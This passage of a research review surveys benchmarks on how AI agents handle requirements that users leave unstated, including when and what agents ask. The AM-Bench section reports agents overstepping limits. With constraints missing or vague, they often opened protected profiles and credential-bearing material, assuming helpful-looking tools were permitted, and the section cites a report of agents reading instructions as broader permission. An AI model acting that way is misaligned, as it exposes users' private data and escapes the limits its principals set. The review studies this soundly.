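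Unlike the accident record, this method provides a list, written before anything failed, of what the user wanted. Its weakness is that the researchers choose what to hide. A requirement that somebody wrote down and then deleted, like the contract clauses that Arbel and Hoffman hid from their readers, may differ from one that a real user never thought to mention.

### Guessing from the prompt alone

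*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that developers write once and reuse for many customers. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the rest, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. Automated checkers, which agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time, then measured how often the output met each requirement.

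In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a short summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. For example, a travel adviser should warn about bad weather when it is likely.

Developers often stated requirements that the models would have met anyway. When the researchers left out requirements taken from real developers' prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them. Leaving out a requirement helps only when the reader is likely to fill it in, and these developers seem to have misjudged how likely the models were to do so.

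Stating a requirement that a model already meets can still be useful, because each update changes the model. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. GPT-4o's August version was 48% less likely than its May 2024 version to write answers that a reader could skim.

Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the researchers added more of them to a prompt. The smaller Llama model had more trouble than the others. Choosing which requirements to state, and how to state them, raised accuracy by 4.8% on average.

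The main models in this study, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, are now several generations old, so the 41.1% and 19% figures don't describe current systems. The difference between format and conditional requirements may last longer, since a behavior that suits almost every user is easier to train than one that depends on the situation. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if even one of three annotators thought it important, so some of the "failures" may concern things most users would not miss.

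### Taking away the goal, the context or the rules

*AM-Bench* tests newer models on practical computer work, such as setting folder permissions or compiling a sales report. It combines five models from the DeepSeek, GPT and GLM families with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and carry out its actions. Each of the 48 tasks has a full version and six versions with a gap in the goal, the context or the constraints. Running every combination three times gave 20,160 runs.

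The researchers either made a detail vague or removed it. In one task, the full request is for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal gives only the file's location. To remove context from a sales report task, the researchers left out which data source was authoritative and how to submit the result. To remove constraints, they cut rules about which material the agent may open.

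A run counts as complete if the agent produced the intended result through the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent obeyed every rule in the full version, including any it was not shown.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
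| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The 13.8% for a missing goal is less alarming than it looks, because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what to do counted as not finishing. But many agents stopped without asking. For one pairing of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal broke no rules and did not finish, and the agent had asked for something in only 55 of them.

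When the context had gaps, most runs also ended unfinished, and agents processed more tokens (word fragments) than with any other kind of gap. They processed about 181,000 per run when the context was ambiguous and 166,000 when it was missing, compared with 107,000 for the full version. The increase was probably because they had to search through several possible sources.

Missing constraints had the opposite effect from missing goals. Agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but broke the hidden rules in more than 95% of runs, and no run was both complete and compliant.

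The researchers changed more than the rule, so that figure doesn't measure how rarely agents respect an unstated prohibition. In the full version of a meeting-scheduling task, the request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The descriptions of the tools that open them include warnings that these tools expose private data or credentials and aren't needed for the task. The version without constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the profile is then following its instructions, and a careful human assistant would probably open it too. The guidelines for writing these versions allowed such invitations, so other tasks may contain them.

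The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test. For the same meeting, it still bans clearly secret material but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the final submission. Across all the tasks, agents stayed within the intended rules in 46.6% of runs with ambiguous constraints. They often seem to have assumed that a tool was permitted because it looked helpful. OpenAI likewise reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended.

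### Needs that the surroundings reveal

An agent can learn what a request leaves out from the user's environment. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. Each request had an unstated requirement that an agent could discover by looking through the phone.

In one test scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can wear one earbud and hear a podcast. Besides connecting them, the agent has to turn on mono audio, so that both earbuds play the full sound, and centre the volume balance, which leans heavily to the right. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to resume it. The agent passes only if it does all of this.

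The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual criteria on average, so many of its failures were near misses. The last column below is a plain average of the 16 models' published scores.

| Category | Example of what the user leaves unsaid | Scenarios | GPT-5.2-pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | "Do not disturb" should still let emergency contacts through | 70 | 51.4% | 25% |
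| Catastrophic risk | Deleting old files should spare those with no backup | 56 | 48.2% | 29% |
| Privacy and security | Forwarded emails should not reveal internal remarks on pricing | 46 | 47.8% | 22% |
| Accessibility | A user with poor sight needs larger text on a video call | 33 | 42.4% | 27% |

Privacy has the lowest average, but the groups are too small for the ranking to mean much. Models don't appear to have mastered any category.

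The 48.3% does not estimate how often agents miss unstated needs in everyday use. While drafting the scenarios, the researchers had a language model make each one harder until a test model failed it. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. If every model handled 900 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly, this filter would discard all 900, and the pass rate on the rest would not reflect them. The filter also removed scenarios that every model failed, so the figure could be too high or too low for the requests the researchers began with. The agents also could not ask the user anything.

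Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 failed runs in which the agent had met some of the criteria and could have discovered what it needed to meet the rest. Agents acted before checking things like the calendar or the connected devices, switched on a main feature without the settings it depended on, and changed settings without considering whether the change should be temporary.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Giving models more time to reason added at most 1.5 percentage points. All of these models now have successors, so the scores may be out of date, but the uneven progress is a reason not to assume they fixed the problem.

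Models also struggle with requirements that a request only hints at. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks in which the agent has to recommend a single product. The shopper's wishes are spread over the request, a stored profile and answers to questions, and the request only hints at some of them. On average, the models chose correctly 51.8% of the time when there was at most one such hint and 27.2% of the time when there were three or more. Adding plainly stated requirements had no comparable effect, so having more requirements to remember does not explain the drop.

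Finding the information was only part of the difficulty. Almost every model opened the shopper's profile, but GPT-5.4 satisfied 69.8% of the wishes recorded there, compared with 88.1% of those in the request. The profile seems to have influenced its final choice less than the request did.

### How often agents ask, and about what

Under the guard-or-ask rule from the previous section, asking is most useful when a wrong guess would have serious consequences and the system is unsure which way to guess. Agents in *AM-Bench* partly followed this rule. They asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, since almost any guess would then waste the work, but in only 4.9% when the constraints were missing.

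To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that included a question with the average result for the full version of the same task. Estimated completion with a missing goal rose from 13.8% to 38.0%. Compliance with missing constraints rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because so few agents had asked. Across the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, against 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses, so a low rate of asking is not due to the model alone.

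A second experiment looked at what the questions were about. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. Another language model played 44 users who differed in age, education, income and experience. It saw the complete task, wrote the opening request as each user might, and answered the agent's questions. In one case, the original task named three particular businesses, but the model, playing an older user, asked for a gym nearby.

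With these requests, agents completed 44% of the original task on average, compared with 69% when they received the original wording. Omissions explain only part of the drop. Of the 1,230 runs that scored below the original wording, 17.1% lost points solely on requirements that the user never raised. In 59.9%, the agent attempted something the user had asked for but got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent was right to stop because the user wanted to see a draft or review the work first, but the automatic check marked the run as a failure. Omissions accounted for 22.9% of the lower-scoring runs with the older users and 6.2% of those with the experts.

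Real users would probably leave out more than the simulated users, who had the whole list of requirements in front of them. On the information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's simulated users stated about 76% of the requirements, including in reply to questions. The business students in the study of objectives produced 44% of their objectives unaided. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with 451 people that found simulated users gave more complete information at the start than real ones.

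Agents rarely asked questions where doing so would have helped. Omissions were concentrated in the information tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of those runs. The nine models asked 609 questions in total across both kinds of task. Of these, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

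Some of the 53% were useful. On tasks that ended in an action, such as sending a job offer, agents asked questions in 78% of the runs in which the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation. Asking for confirmation repeats something the user said, but the user had requested it. The 24% figure, which is low, is the better measure of how well the questions found omissions.

Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Average completion on the simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance. On the action tasks in their original wording, which was already complete, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472.

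The simulated users' answers were part of the problem, since 78% added details that were not in the task and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The experiment therefore shows that a compulsory question does not help when the answers are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about whether one would help with people who know what they want.

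### When the answers are good

Reliable answers can help a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client until it is satisfied, and then writes the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every test. The researchers ran two models under three conditions:

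| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The conditions in *SWE-Clar* favoured asking. The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details, including how to start the software and what its inputs and outputs should look like. The client answered from a complete list of requirements, and another model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. This setup nearly guaranteed the reliable answers that the guard-or-ask calculation assumed.

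The low scores of agents that asked no questions probably exaggerate how badly they guessed. An automatic test has to start the program and read its output, so an agent that picks the wrong command or file format can fail every test, even if a client would have been happy with the rest of the program. Nobody could guess such details from general knowledge of what clients want.

Asking the client questions did not close the whole gap, partly because agents can misunderstand the answers. In a separate run, each agent had to explain the requirements. Agents wrongly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, depending on which of the nine tested models they used. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 67% of the tasks.

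In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients could apparently state most of them soon after they started talking to someone. This suggests that they had left them out because they forgot them or thought them obvious, more than because they didn't know them. The count cannot include requirements that neither side mentioned.

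Some missing facts matter more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) began with 112 software problem reports that experts had judged badly underspecified. They sorted the missing information into six kinds, including details of the error, the behaviour the user expected, and the steps that reproduce the problem. They then had GPT-5 rewrite fuller reports to leave out some of these kinds of information. On a sample of 700, a coding agent solved 43.8% of the problems when given the fuller reports and 23.7% when given the rewritten ones.

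Details of the error had the strongest link with success, followed by guidance on how to make the repair, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. The researchers also argue that the kinds of information people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but the paper's main figures are inconsistent. According to the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the reports and error details from 33%. The table reverses these numbers. If the table is right, error details are both the most common omission and the one most closely tied to failure.

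A good question must also be one the user can answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. Users could typically say which URL appeared in an error message, for example, but not what was happening inside the program's cache. Asking more questions often didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse by filling the agent's context with irrelevant material.

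Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train a small model that only asks questions. They rewarded it for asking about the kinds of information most closely tied to success, for asking questions users could answer, and for avoiding repetition. The coding agent solved about 37% of problems whether the small model or GPT-5 asked the questions, but the small model asked fewer per report (3.0, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5).

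### Where human and model blind spots overlap

None of these experiments sorted its gaps into the four kinds of omission found in the engineering record, so the comparison below is an inference from studies that used different tasks, models and scoring.

The closest evidence on abnormal inputs and faults is the low score for conditional requirements in Yang and colleagues' study. A rule for a failed sensor, like a rule for bad weather, matters only in a situation the writer may not be picturing. But none of these studies tested a late message or an out-of-range reading, and current coding models may handle the routine cases by default. In one *SWE-Clar* task, the agent's explanation of a filter left out what should happen when no item matched, but its program handled that case correctly.

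Acting without checking is the weakness that matters for facts about the outside world. Agents on the simulated iPhone missed facts that one more check would have revealed. The Ariane 5 engineers needed to know how a different rocket would fly, and none of these tests hid a fact so remote from the task. Success on the simulated iPhone would therefore not show that an agent could find an assumption like theirs.

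The agents had trouble with states and interactions, and their problems resemble those found in spacecraft. The AirPods inherit an old volume setting, and switching to mono pauses the podcast. In both cases, a later step has to deal with the state an earlier action left on the phone, like the touchdown flag that nobody cleared on Mars Polar Lander. An agent that treats each setting as a separate job will miss these connections, as specification writers do when they describe one function at a time.

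The overlap between what writers leave out and what agents seldom ask about is probably greatest for prohibitions, because the work can go ahead without them. The 4.9% rate of asking fits this explanation, even allowing for the way *AM-Bench* invited agents to open restricted material.

Writers can safely leave out format requirements because most users want the same format and models have learned to provide it. Leaving out a requirement because it seems obvious may thus be fairly harmless when nearly everyone agrees on it, as long as the model was trained on what they agree about. Omissions that depend on an unusual situation are harder for both the writer and the model.

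Models often seem to have the knowledge they need. Arbel and Hoffman's models could usually recover a contract term once they knew one was missing. Agents in *EComAgentBench* read shoppers' profiles and then chose products that didn't match. In people, this pattern would suggest forgetting more than ignorance, and a reminder can fix forgetting.

### Giving a model the list

Several experiments come close to testing whether a list of common omissions would help. Parveen and colleagues gave a language model statistics from comparable projects, but the model only had to review a document, not act on it. Andročec's security paragraph changed what coding tools built, but it asked for particular mechanisms rather than listing common omissions.

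The question-asking model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained is the closest of the three, because its rewards reflected a ranking of which kinds of missing information had mattered before. It learned several other things at the same time, so its success does not show how much the ranking contributed. The ranking also came from the same sort of software reports that the model later handled, whereas a list drawn from spacecraft and process plants would have to transfer to a less similar field.

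A direct test would give the same model the same requests under four conditions:

1. no extra help
2. a general warning that people usually leave out about half of what they want
3. a list of the kinds of condition that people tend to omit
4. the same list with an omission rate for each kind

The general warning condition is needed because a warning alone helped the business students. Without it, researchers could mistake the effect of trying harder for the effect of the list. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether giving the rates along with the names helps more than giving the names alone.

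The requests should come from people who want the results and who mark, before seeing any output, which conditions they do and don't want. Researchers would then count the omitted conditions that the model met, the questions it asked and the unwanted features it added. If they didn't count the unwanted features, a model that built everything on the list would get the best score.
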